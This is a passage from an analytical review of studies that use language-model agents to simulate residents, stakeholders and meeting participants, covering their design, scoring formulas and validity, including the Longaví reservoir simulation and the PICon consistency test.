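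### A fishbowl in Beijing

A district has far more than six residents, but a transcript with hundreds of speakers would be slow and expensive to process. To avoid this, *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the fishbowl discussion, a format from real planning workshops. An inner circle talks while an outer circle listens, and people swap places between rounds.

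They simulated 1,000 residents in each of two Beijing districts, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, with ages, education and family sizes drawn from census data. Each resident had a home and listed the three to five facilities it needed most. The residents ran on GPT-3.5, and the planner ran on a version of GPT-4 that could read a map. The planner had to assign one of eight uses, such as school, clinic or park, to each of 42 vacant plots.

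1. The planner proposes a plan for the whole district, following guidelines by human experts.
2. The software draws 50 residents from one of the district's four neighbourhoods. Each reads what the plan would put within 500 metres of home and comments in under 100 words.
3. A model summarises the comments and the other residents receive the summary. Another 50 then speak, for three rounds in all.
4. The planner revises that neighbourhood's plots in the light of the summaries, and the process moves to the next neighbourhood.

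The listeners therefore get only a summary of the conversation. In one printed exchange, a 40-year-old woman's agent had listed a school, a clinic and recreation as its needs. It first declared itself satisfied, though the plan put no clinic within 500 metres. It then read a summary in which one resident wanted a clinic in Area 3 and a recreation area in Area 9, and it asked for the same things "to support the requests of my neighbors". Area 3 was more than 500 metres from its home, and Area 9 was the nearest park. Zhou and colleagues regard the spread of such requests as a way for minorities to be heard. It could also come from the model's tendency to go along with whatever it has just read.

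They scored the final plans on four measures. Service is the average share of basic services, such as schools and shops, within 500 metres of an agent's home. Ecology is the share of agents living within 300 metres of a park or open space. Satisfaction is the share of each agent's own listed needs within 500 metres, and inclusion is the same figure for disadvantaged groups.

In Huilongguan, the simulation and a team of eight professional planners both scored 0.756 on service, but the simulation scored higher on satisfaction (0.787 against 0.650). Removing the discussion, so that residents only reported their opinions separately, lowered satisfaction and inclusion by 4% to 6%. Three rounds of discussion gave higher satisfaction than one (0.787 against 0.738), and a fourth brought no further gain.

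The service and ecology scores use a map to measure whether a plan puts clinics and parks within a short straight-line distance of homes. These scores are useful, but they don't take residents' views into account, so they can't show whether people in Huilongguan want another clinic, would use it, or would rather keep what stands on the plot. The satisfaction score is based on needs that came from the agents. The simulated planner heard from those agents and the professionals didn't, so the planner's higher score shows that it responded to them. Zhou and colleagues collected no views from real residents, and they left out land ownership and building costs, which real residents would probably bring up.

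### The Longaví reservoir

In *Who Speaks for the Water?*, Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues (2026) used much more local evidence to build their agents. They simulated a dispute over a large reservoir proposed for the Longaví River basin in Chile, where most farms are small and farmers near the end of a canal get less water. They based the agents' profiles on nine interviews and a survey of 293 water users, and drew the agents' arguments from 456 press articles and official documents.

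The simulation has seven kinds of actor: 75 smallholders, 25 larger producers with modern irrigation, three canal presidents, a forestry company, the state waterworks agency in charge of the project, the river users' organisation that allocates water, and an environmental NGO. All of them run on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters that fits on a laptop. The researchers set the starting stances so that no side dominated, with about 41% in favour.

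The simulation runs for 24 monthly steps and has no general meeting. Agents talk in pairs along a network based on the fieldwork. One agent writes a message tailored to the other's profile, the other replies, and an evaluator judges from the reply whether the receiver has changed position. At the end of each month, a model condenses all the messages into one summary, which goes into every agent's prompt for the next month.

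The stance *o* of agent *j* runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). It changes by

$$o_j^{(t)} = o_j^{(t-1)} + \alpha_j \cdot \Delta o$$

where Δ*o* is −1, 0 or 1, the direction the evaluator reads in the reply, and α is the agent's susceptibility, between 0 and 1. Take an invented smallholder who starts in favour, at 1.

| Month | Reply to a neighbour's argument | Δ*o* | Stance if α = 1 | Stance if α = 0.5 |
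|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concedes that large farms would get most of the water | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | Rejects a claim about costs | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| 3 | Accepts that the agency has broken promises | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

The rule records only the direction of a reply, so for a given agent a grudging concession moves the stance as far as a complete conversion. Nothing in the rule pulls the farmer back towards the original position. The farm's location on the canal still affects the farmer's stance in month three only if it appears in the language model's output.

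The researchers ran four scenarios, with and without the users' organisation and the NGO, and with a low or high chance that connected agents would talk.

| Users' organisation and NGO | Chance of talking | Highest support | Month when support reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.2 | 52% | 14 |
| Absent | 0.9 | 46% | 10 |
| Present | 0.2 | 41% | 8 |
| Present | 0.9 | 42% | 7 |

In every scenario, all the agents ended up opposing the reservoir, including the forestry company, whose profile favours it, and the state agency that was supposed to build it. Their arguments stayed varied throughout, so a reader of the messages might not have noticed that the agents no longer disagreed.

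### The basin's politics or the model's habits?

Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues attribute the result to local distrust. In their survey, 84% of water users saw the state agency as absent from the area, and 57% thought the same of the users' organisation. On this account, arguments about fairness and broken promises gradually left supporters with nothing to say. This explanation is plausible, but a farmer can distrust an agency and still want the water. The starting stances were a design choice, so neither they nor the final stances correspond to measured opinions about the reservoir.

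The comparison between scenarios shows that adding the two organisations made opposition unanimous sooner. But opposition became unanimous in every scenario, and all of them used the same language model and much the same profiles. The model, the profiles or anything else that stayed fixed could therefore have caused the unanimity.

The outcome of a discussion may depend on the model behind the agents. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran the same discussion of electric-car subsidies with different models, giving the agents firm and opposing personas. After 20 rounds, the GPT-4.1 agents were still in two separate camps, with a spread of 0.75. The Claude Opus 5 agents had a spread of 0.18, and only 60% were still on their original side. When agents on these models answered the surveys without any discussion, all of them kept their side. Depending on which model they used, an analyst might have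 concluded that the dispute was easy to resolve or that it was hopeless.

Their tests didn't include Qwen3-8B, but studies of similar models suggest that its agents' opinions would converge. *DEBATE* (2025) compares groups of four people with groups of agents on Llama 3.1 8B. In 20 groups that human annotators checked, disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among the people and by 0.33 among the agents. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that agents' susceptibility to the group averaged over 80% for every kind of model tested. Agents on Qwen2.5, a predecessor of the Longaví model, behaved much as predicted by a classic formula in which people average the opinions around them. Adding agents may not help, since in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), simulated chat groups on Llama 3.1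 8B grew more alike as they expanded from four members towards 32.

Convergence alone doesn't explain the direction. Averaging a nearly even split should leave everyone near the middle, but the Longaví agents all ended up opposed, so something in the exchanges must have favoured opposition. It could be the distrust written into the profiles, which would reflect the basin's politics, or a dislike of dams in the model's training text, which Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. A small bias would probably be enough, because each agent that switches starts sending messages for its new side, and every agent sees the trend in the monthly summary. In the sixth month of the slowest scenario, 15 exchanges moved an agent towards opposition and nine towards support. From the eighth month on, every change was towards opposition.

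Some of the more specific findings follow partly from the design. The study concludes that the state agency's formal authority gave it little persuasive power, but the model description defines the agency as a collector of arguments "without persuasive capacity". The NGO's 67% success rate in one scenario comes from two conversations out of three. Fairness and water security were prominent among the agents' arguments, as they were in the fieldwork, but the agents drew their arguments from documents about the same dispute.

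So the study can't separate the effects of the basin's politics from those of the model's tendencies. The obvious next step is to repeat it with other language models, as its researchers also recommend. They could also remove the lines about distrust from the profiles, or simulate a reservoir that farmers in a similar basin are known to have welcomed. If the agents unanimously rejected that one too, we could learn little about Longaví from the study's result. A sealed monologue, in which agents never see one another's messages, would show whether the drift occurs without discussion.

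### Learning from recorded meetings

*Point of Order* models named individuals, whereas the Longaví profiles describe types of people. It uses public Zoom recordings of an appeals court in Washington, DC, the Albemarle school board and a district council in New Zealand. Software identifies who is talking from the name on the highlighted video tile, producing 1.72 million words of transcript with a speaker for every line. GPT-5 then writes a profile of each person from their 25 longest speeches and labels each turn with what it does, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification.

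The researchers compared prompting a model with these profiles against fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on the transcripts. They used several measures of how closely an agent resembled the real speaker. Perplexity is how uncertain the model is about the words the real person said next, so lower is better. Fine-tuning cut average perplexity from 20.4 to 10.3, and adding the action labels lowered it to 6.6. The fool rate is the share of an agent's turns that a classifier trained to recognise one person accepts as that person's. Attribution is a harder test because another classifier must pick the right speaker from the six to eight in each dataset. Random guessing would succeed about 12% to 17% of the time.

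For the meeting as a whole, GPT-5 judged whether the agents meaningfully discussed each agenda item and whether they attempted a vote when the agenda called for one. Its judgements matched the majority of human annotators in about nine cases out of ten. These are the results without action labels:

| Model | Method | Fool rate | Correct attribution | Agenda items covered | Votes attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
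| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt | 26% | 16% | 63% | 17% |
| | Fine-tuned | 51% | 23% | 94% | 55% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | Prompt | 38% | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| | Fine-tuned | 58% | 28% | 47% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Prompt | 33% | 15% | 81% | 16% |
| | Fine-tuned | 56% | 31% | 73% | 32% |

Fine-tuning made the agents sound more like board members and judges in general, but much less often like one particular board member or judge. It improved agenda coverage for only one of the three models. It raised the number of votes, but for two models the timetable described earlier raised it more. With times in the prompt and no fine-tuning, LLaMA attempted 59% of the votes and Qwen 50%. A council that wants its simulated meeting to reach a decision should probably try a timed agenda before paying for training.

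*Point of Order* calls its measures of speaker likeness "persona fidelity". These measures cover how a person talks and not what they would decide, so the term is narrower than fidelity in the sense of matching real people's answers. The vote measure also doesn't check which way members vote. A simulated board member could sound like the real member, reach the item on masks on time, call for a vote and then vote the opposite way, and the simulation would still score well on both.

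## Questioning the agents about themselves

If nobody mentioned the pharmacy in the simulated meeting, the council's staff can't learn from the transcript what the wheelchair user's agent would have said about it. They can ask the agent directly, as researchers have done since the first simulations built on language models. An agent questionnaire is an interview or standard survey that researchers give an agent to judge it. The method is quick and cheap, but the agent's persona description is in its context while it answers.

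### An interview in a simulated town

Park and colleagues began this practice with the 25 characters in their simulated town. Each character started as a paragraph of description and then built up a memory stream, a record in plain English of what it had seen, said and planned. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters, asking five questions in each of five categories.

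| Group | Example | What a good answer draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | What is your occupation? | The opening description |
| Memory | Who is running for election? | A conversation in the memory stream |
| Plans | What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow? | The character's schedule |
| Reactions | Your breakfast is burning. What would you do? | Common sense |
| Reflections | What would you give this acquaintance for a birthday? | Several memories combined |

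None of the 25 questions asks a character to take a side on anything, so the council couldn't use the list unchanged.

Four versions of the software answered the questions. The full version could draw on its observations, plans and "reflections", which are general conclusions the model periodically draws from its memories. The second version had no reflections, the third had neither reflections nor plans, and the fourth had none of the three. For a human comparison, a different crowdworker for each character watched a replay of the character's two days, read its memory stream and wrote answers in its voice.

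Park and colleagues then recruited 100 people online. Each watched a replay of one character's life, saw one question from each group with the answers from all five sources, and ranked the sources from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that extends the Elo system used in chess. A source gains points by ranking above others, and more points if those others are highly rated.

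| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full version | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Only the differences between ratings have a meaning. Leaving ties aside, TrueSkill puts the chance that source *A* ranks above source *B* at

$$P(A > B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

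where *μ* is a source's rating, *σ* is the uncertainty about that rating (about 0.7 here), *β* is how much performance varies from one comparison to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. With TrueSkill's usual *β* of 25/6, the full version would rank above the crowdworkers about 88% of the time, and above the version without reflections about 69% of the time.

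Park and colleagues also describe the gap between the top and bottom versions as eight standard deviations. This can make the gap sound larger than it is, because the standard deviation here is the uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people take part. By the formula above, the bottom version would still beat the top one about 7% of the time.

The researchers intended the crowdworkers as a low bar, to test whether the software reached basic competence, and didn't claim to measure the best that people could do. Four of the 25 crowdworkers wrote incoherent or out-of-character answers, which other workers had to replace. The difference between the crowdworkers and the weakest version of the software wasn't statistically significant.

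### Forgotten and embellished memories

The interviews also exposed errors that a casual observer of the town would have missed. Rajiv's agent said it hadn't been following the election closely, even though it had heard that Sam was standing. Tom's agent knew what it was supposed to discuss at a Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure whether there was a party, because the software had retrieved one memory and missed another.

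The agents embellished other answers. Isabella's agent correctly said that Sam was running for office, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko's agent said that its neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the language model's training text. The agents rarely invented a whole experience, but embellishments are harder to catch than gaps because the rest of the answer is true.

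Catching such errors requires comparing the answers with the record. When an agent said it knew about the election or the party, Park and colleagues looked for the conversation in which it had found out. By this measure, the number of agents who knew about Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight over the two days. After their simulated meeting, the council's staff could likewise ask the shop owner's agent what the transport officer promised about deliveries, then look for the promise in the transcript.

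The ratings are out of date. They describe a 2023 version of ChatGPT that couldn't process two days of memories at once, so the software had to choose which ones to include in the prompt. Current models can process a six-person meeting without reaching their limit.

Later work has reused the interview questions with different software. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut the number of tokens needed to run a three-character version of the town to 31% of the original, mainly by storing and reusing routines. To check that the agents were still as good, they asked them the same interview questions, but without human raters to rank the answers. They published the answers and pointed out that one character, Klaus, knew his occupation and could describe people he had met. This check would reveal a serious failure, but not a modest decline, because the answers weren't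 ranked against those of the original system.

### Personality inventories

A standard personality inventory gives a number for each trait, so nobody has to read and judge the answers as they would in an interview. Researchers most often use the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 short statements about openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The agent rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. If a statement describes the opposite of the trait, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6. The score for each trait is the average of its ratings after this adjustment.

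Suppose the shop owner's agent gives 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to "is reserved". Both items count towards extraversion, but the second is reversed and becomes 6 − 2 = 4, so the two average 4. Reversed items limit the effect of automatic agreement, as the balanced stance questions do. But only three of the eight extraversion items are reversed, so an agent that answers 4 to everything scores 3.25 instead of a neutral 3.

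Even when items are reversed, respondents may be tempted to give answers that make them look good. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents*, call questionnaires of this kind the most established way to measure human personality, but warn that people may shade their answers towards what others approve of. Language models have a similar tendency. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions' answers indicated more openness, more agreeableness and less neuroticism. The persona of an anxious or irritable resident therefore has to override the model's usual answers.

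An inventory can also test whether an activity changes the agents. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, tried this with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They told "creative" agents that they were extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and told "analytical" agents that they were the opposite on all five. The agents completed the inventory, wrote a personal story of about 800 words, and completed the inventory again. In a second version, each agent wrote its story after reading one by an agent from the other group.

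The creative agents' scores barely moved in either version. The analytical agents' scores moved towards those of the creative agents after they had read a creative agent's story, but moved even further when they had written alone. Frisch and Giulianelli concluded that these agents were inconsistent rather than persuaded. A council that gave its agents an inventory before and after the meeting would need a similar comparison, such as scores from before and after a sealed monologue.

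When the agents wrote stories alone, a simple classifier that counted types of words identified which group had written each one 98.5% of the time. After the agents had read each other's work, its accuracy fell to 66%. The creative agents' inventory scores had stayed the same, but their language changed more than that of the analytical agents.

### Five stakeholders in an energy debate

Personality is only loosely related to what someone thinks of a cycle lane. In *Persona Alchemy*, Kim, Chang and Wang (2025) come closer to the council's problem by judging simulated stakeholders on how they respond to arguments about a public issue. They built five agents for a debate on renewable energy, including a coal-mining executive and a renewable energy consultant. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, and other models answered 550 questions as each character. During a conversation, the software retrieves the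 answers relevant to the topic and adds them to the prompt of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B.

They scored the agents on six constructs from Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, which explains behaviour partly by what people believe they can do and what they learn from others:

- self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own ability to make a difference
- behavioural capability, or knowing how to act
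- expectations about what one's actions will achieve
- self-regulation, or setting goals and keeping to them
- observational learning, or picking up what others do
- reinforcements, or how one responds to praise and results

Each agent read a series of statements that contradicted its views. The executive, for instance, read about jobs in renewable energy, and the consultant read about the carbon footprint of solar panels. Every statement had a hidden reliability value, which was highest for peer-reviewed research. A separate copy of the same small model then scored each reply by comparing it with sample statements for each construct. The researchers ran each condition 100 times and fitted this equation:

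$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \sum_{k=2}^{7} \beta_k X_k + u + \varepsilon$$

*y* is the agent's pattern of response, *C* is the contradicting information, the six *X* terms are the constructs, *u* allows for differences between repetitions, and *ε* is what the equation leaves unexplained. *R*², the share of the variation in *y* that the equation accounts for, was between 0.58 and 0.61 for the five agents. The effect of contradicting information, *β*₁, was between 1.71 and 1.74.

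Kim and colleagues take these figures as evidence of consistent, psychologically plausible agents. The figures show that the software responds to contradiction in a regular way. This is useful to a developer, because an agent with an *R*² of 0.2 might have a faulty persona or retrieval system. But the study measured no real stakeholders, so nobody knows what the figures should be. An executive who always dismissed the evidence for solar power and one who always accepted it could both produce a high *R*².

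A plain agent, built without the framework, had a higher *R*² (0.83) but a much smaller response to contradiction (0.36). Kim and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign of rigidity. If they are right, a better fit doesn't necessarily mean a better agent, which makes *R*² hard to interpret. Only figures from people could show at what point regularity becomes rigidity.

The five agents were also too similar. Once the equation allowed for contradicting information, differences between them accounted for only 0.02% of the variation. Simulating both a coal executive and a consultant is useful because they might react differently. The shared model and scoring method probably determined most of the result, though Kim and colleagues see the similarity as a sign that the framework works for any stakeholder.

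The scoring method also has weaknesses. Its sample statements are about green habits, such as saving energy at home, so it isn't clear what score an executive should get for being confident in his mine. The same six constructs also define the response that the equation predicts, so some of the fit may come from this overlap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using one model as the scorer could bias the results, and that they didn't test the agents with people. A direct test would be to show real executives and consultants the same statements and score their replies the same way.

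### Reading the prompt back

If an agent's prompt says that it is extroverted and the agent then agrees that it is outgoing, it may only be repeating its prompt. This circularity objection applies to much of the evidence so far. Frisch and Giulianelli's prompts named the same five traits that their inventory measured. In *Persona Alchemy*, a question about the executive's values can retrieve an answer about them that a model has already written. A correct answer in these cases shows that the model can find a sentence and rephrase it, which any current model can do.

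Questions that the persona already answers are useful for finding faults, because if an agent contradicts its own persona, something has gone wrong with the model or the prompt. Correct answers to these questions are only weak evidence that the agent resembles a real person.

The objection may apply to what agents do as well as what they say. When Yu and colleagues ran their three-character town many times, the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity. Their behaviour stayed close to their written profiles, and the randomness in the model mostly changed the wording. New activities appeared when the researchers added randomly chosen memories to the prompt. In one run, Isabella's agent received the memory "toilet is idle" and decided to clean the toilet before its Valentine's Day party.

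Defenders of questionnaires can reply that a good question can't be answered just by repeating the prompt. Park and colleagues asked Maria's agent what it might give another character, Wolfgang, for his birthday. Without reflections, the agent said it didn't know what he liked, even though they had talked many times. With reflections, it suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, which it had to infer from what it had learned about him.

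The reply is sound, but it doesn't apply to every question the prompt leaves unanswered. No persona includes instructions for a burning breakfast, yet almost anyone would turn off the stove, so the answer reveals little about the character. An answer that distinguishes one character from another may still come from a stereotype in the model's training text. The most useful questions are those the persona doesn't answer and real people would answer in different ways.

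Nobody has a list of correct answers to such questions. If the agent simulating the wheelchair user says that parking bays round the corner would be acceptable, the council can't tell whether that is right without asking wheelchair users. But it can check whether the agent later acts consistently with its answer.

### What agents profess and what they do

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents act in line with their own stated preferences. The paper gives the example of a thirsty person who dislikes sweet drinks, whom we expect to ask for water when offered a can of soda. The researchers created agents with American demographic profiles and asked each to rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The nine statements ranged from the value of taxes to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. They then asked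 each agent nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others could sway it.

The researchers paired the agents to discuss the topic, and another model scored how far they agreed by the end, again from 1 to 5. In the most detailed experiment, with agents running on Qwen2.5 7B, agents with similar preferences agreed more than agents with different ones, as expected. But pairs with completely opposed preferences still averaged about 3.6, on the agreeing side of the scale, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3.

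Mooney and colleagues estimated what the opposed pairs should have scored by assuming that these pairs would disagree as strongly as like-minded pairs agreed. This gives an average of about 1.8, half the observed average. The assumption is questionable because people with opposed views are often polite to each other, and the study did not have people hold the same conversations for comparison.

Two other findings don't depend on that assumption. Pairs of agents that strongly disliked something scored 0.62 points lower on agreement than pairs that strongly liked it. If the council's agents behaved this way, two opponents of the cycle lane would seem less united than two supporters. The agents' claims about their own stubbornness also poorly predicted how they behaved. Among the most strongly opposed pairs, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness produced more agreement than pairs in which both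 agents had said they were hard to sway.

Mooney and colleagues repeated their tests on seven small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. None showed the expected level of disagreement, and none treated shared dislike like shared enthusiasm. Larger models may behave differently, since the GPT-4.1 agents in the study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues stayed in opposing camps for 20 rounds. A council would therefore have to run these tests on the model it plans to use.

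Han and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour on tasks other than conversation. In one task, 12 instruction-tuned models answered moral dilemmas, then answered them again after seeing a user's conflicting opinion. In another, they chose how many cards to turn over in a game that rewards good cards and penalises bad ones. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

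The team then gave the models personas. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire scores but left risk-taking in the card game about the same. Someone who saw only the questionnaire scores would have concluded that the personas worked.

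Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of the links between traits and behaviour running in the same direction as in humans. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, which could have been luck. So the gap might narrow in more capable models, although the study included no reasoning models.

More recent evidence suggests that the gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave hasn't closed. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, examined 27,803 records of 80 models working on tasks such as programming and research. From the models' actions and wording, they derived six behavioural traits, including how much a model plans and how energetic its language is. The correlations between these traits and the models' Big Five scores averaged only 0.11 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even extraversion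 and energetic language correlated at just 0.07. The study shows that a model's description of itself reveals little about its behaviour, but it leaves open how well a persona would hold, because these models had none.

These results seem to conflict with the simulated Twitter study by Michailidis and Santos, in which a few lines of a persona influenced what agents did too strongly. This may be because the lines in the Twitter study were more specific. "You hate Donald Trump" bears directly on whether to repost an article about him, while "you are agreeable" gives an agent little guidance on a particular moral dilemma. If so, the council's staff will learn more by asking the agents about parking bays and ramps than by giving them a personality test.

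### Six questions for the wheelchair user

Suppose the staff have written this persona:

> You are 46 and use a powered wheelchair. You live a mile from the high street and drive an adapted van whose side ramp needs two metres of clear pavement. You come in twice a week, mainly for the pharmacy. You sit on the council's disability access panel.

They might ask the agent these questions before the meeting:

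| Question | Does the persona answer it? | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How do you usually get to the high street? | Yes | The persona |
| 2. How much room do you need beside your van? | Yes | The persona |
| 3. Does the council listen to disabled residents? | Partly, since sitting on the panel hints at an answer | What the agent says to the transport officer |
| 4. Would two accessible bays round the corner, 80 metres from the pharmacy, be enough? | No | Its reply if the officer offers them |
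| 5. Would you support the lane if you could use it in your wheelchair? | No | Its reply if the cycling parent suggests this |
| 6. From 1 to 5, how likely are you to change your mind during the meeting? | No | Its private stance before and after |

The first two questions only check for faults. Question 3 is harder to interpret than it looks, because one model might treat a seat on the panel as a sign of trust and another as a sign of long-standing frustration. Questions 4 to 6 can reveal something the staff didn't write.

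As with the private stances, the staff should put each question to a fresh copy of the agent and keep the answers out of the meeting. They should also put questions 4 to 6 to an agent whose whole persona is "You use a wheelchair". If its answers are much the same, the persona details about the van, the pharmacy and the panel have made little difference. The staff can test consistency separately by repeating a question in different words.

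Suppose the agent says in 18 of 20 runs that the bays would be too far away, but accepts them in 15 of 20 meetings once the officer offers them politely. The staff then have two conflicting answers from the same persona, and no grounds for reporting either as the view of wheelchair users. But they can ask the real access panel a specific question about the 80 metres of pavement.

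## Testing whether an agent stays consistent

Researchers use "consistency" to mean at least four things, and an agent can pass a test of one while failing a test of another. For example, the wheelchair user's agent is inconsistent in one sense if it rejects the bays round the corner in an interview but accepts them in the meeting.

| What should hold | How the shop owner's agent might fail |
|---|---|
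| It doesn't contradict itself | It mentions two assistants, then says it has always worked alone |
| It doesn't conflict with known facts | It blames falling sales on a supermarket that doesn't exist |
| It gives the same answer when asked again | It has two children in one run and none in the next |
| It has the same character late in a conversation as early | It is blunt in round one and talks like a polite consultant by round six |

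### An interrogation by software

A declassified CIA report from 1954 describes how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. They asked linked questions about a suspect's life, confronted the suspect with facts from other sources, and made the suspect tell the same story repeatedly. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) turns these techniques into a program, PICon, that questions a persona agent through ordinary chat without access to its persona. One language model asks the questions, another picks out claims to check, and a third scores the transcript.

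1. The program asks ten fixed questions about matters such as age, work, income and family.
2. It asks 40 follow-up questions, each building on earlier answers. If the agent says it teaches at a university, the program might ask for the exact code of last semester's course.
3. During these 50 turns, it looks up the places, organisations and other named things that the agent mentions. It asks the agent to confirm that it has found the right one, then compares the agent's claims with the search results.
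4. It asks the ten opening questions again in the same chat. The software's web page at KAIST, the Korean university where the researchers work, shows that these repeats come on top of the 50 turns.

The follow-ups are linked because some contradictions appear only when several answers are combined. One agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then said that it had married in 2018, which can't all be true even though any two of the answers could be.

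The internal score combines cooperativeness, the share of questions that get a proper answer, with the share of answers free of contradiction:

$$S_{\text{coop}} = \frac{n}{T} \qquad S_{\text{nc}} = 1 - \frac{k}{T - t^*} \qquad IC = \frac{2\,S_{\text{coop}}\,S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}} + S_{\text{nc}}}$$

*T* is the number of turns, *n* the number of proper answers, *t*\* the turn with the first proper answer, and *k* the number of later answers that contradict something the agent has already said. Suppose the shop owner's agent answers 45 of 50 questions properly. Its cooperativeness is then 0.9, and if its non-contradiction rate is 0.8, its internal score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.85.

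This formula is the harmonic mean, which drops well below the ordinary average when the two scores are far apart. Both give 0.85 here, but an agent with 0.96 for non-contradiction and 0.20 for cooperativeness would have an average of 0.58 and a harmonic mean of 0.33. With an ordinary average, an agent could score well by dodging every question.

The external score has the same form:

$$EC = \frac{2\,\bar{p}\,c}{\bar{p} + c}$$

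Here *c* is coverage, the share of turns with at least one claim that the program could look up, and *p̄* is the average share of confirmed claims that the search results don't refute. The retest score is the share of the ten opening questions that get a matching answer the second time.

### Eight groups of agents and 63 people

Kim, Im and colleagues tested ten agents from each of eight groups and put 63 people through the same interview.

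| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
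| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched people on all three scores. Nemotron, whose synthetic personas follow the make-up of several national populations, had the best internal score of any agents and nearly equalled people on the retest. The ten detailed characters in Human Simulacra answered slightly more questions properly but contradicted themselves more. DeepPersona's generated profiles produced almost no contradictions, but also few facts that anyone could check.

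The researchers chose agents from Character.ai, a commercial service, that imitate real public figures. These agents made checkable claims in 66% of turns, compared with 51% for people, but about a fifth of those claims were false. On the retest, fewer than half of the agents' answers matched their earlier ones.

The personas by Li and colleagues had the highest retest score of any group, including people. These personas are free-form descriptions of the kind that made every American state vote Democratic in the researchers' simulated election.

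Twin 2K 500 consists of digital copies of real people, built from their answers to more than 500 survey questions. Its agents rarely contradicted themselves but properly answered only 38% of the questions they were asked, probably because a survey file contains little about a person's school or employer. Consistent LLM did worse, although its developers had trained it to reduce contradictions. Most of its replies had nothing to do with the question. OpenCharacter, which also relies on extra training, came last on every measure. Agents from Consistent LLM, OpenCharacter and Character.ai changed even basic facts about themselves, and one changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944.

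Kim, Im and colleagues infer that training a model on personas doesn't guarantee consistency. That is fair, but their comparison can't show that prompting works better, because the five groups that used prompts or retrieval all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while the two trained groups used other models.

A low internal score can also reflect evasion rather than contradiction. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, and scored lower only because they gave fewer proper answers. Evasion is a fault in an interview, but if the shop owner's persona doesn't mention last year's takings, the council should prefer "I don't have the figure" to an invented sum. PICon would score the invented sum higher.

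### Why people have to take the test too

The people in the study contradicted themselves in about three answers out of 50, even though they were describing their own lives. Some lost marks on the retest because the scoring model counted replies such as "I already answered that" as mismatches. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target for an agent meant to resemble a person.

The human scores also show how hard each part of the test is. Nemotron's external score of 0.60 is close to the human score of 0.66, which is low because the web contains little about most private lives. Human Simulacra's retest score of 0.83 is higher, but it falls further short of the human score of 0.94. Because the same model scored both people and agents, some of its mistakes should affect both sets of scores.

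This baseline is only a rough guide to how often a 75-year-old resident would slip up in her first language. The participants recruited one another, were mostly in their 20s to 40s, and included many Koreans, who answered in English.

### Asking again in a new session

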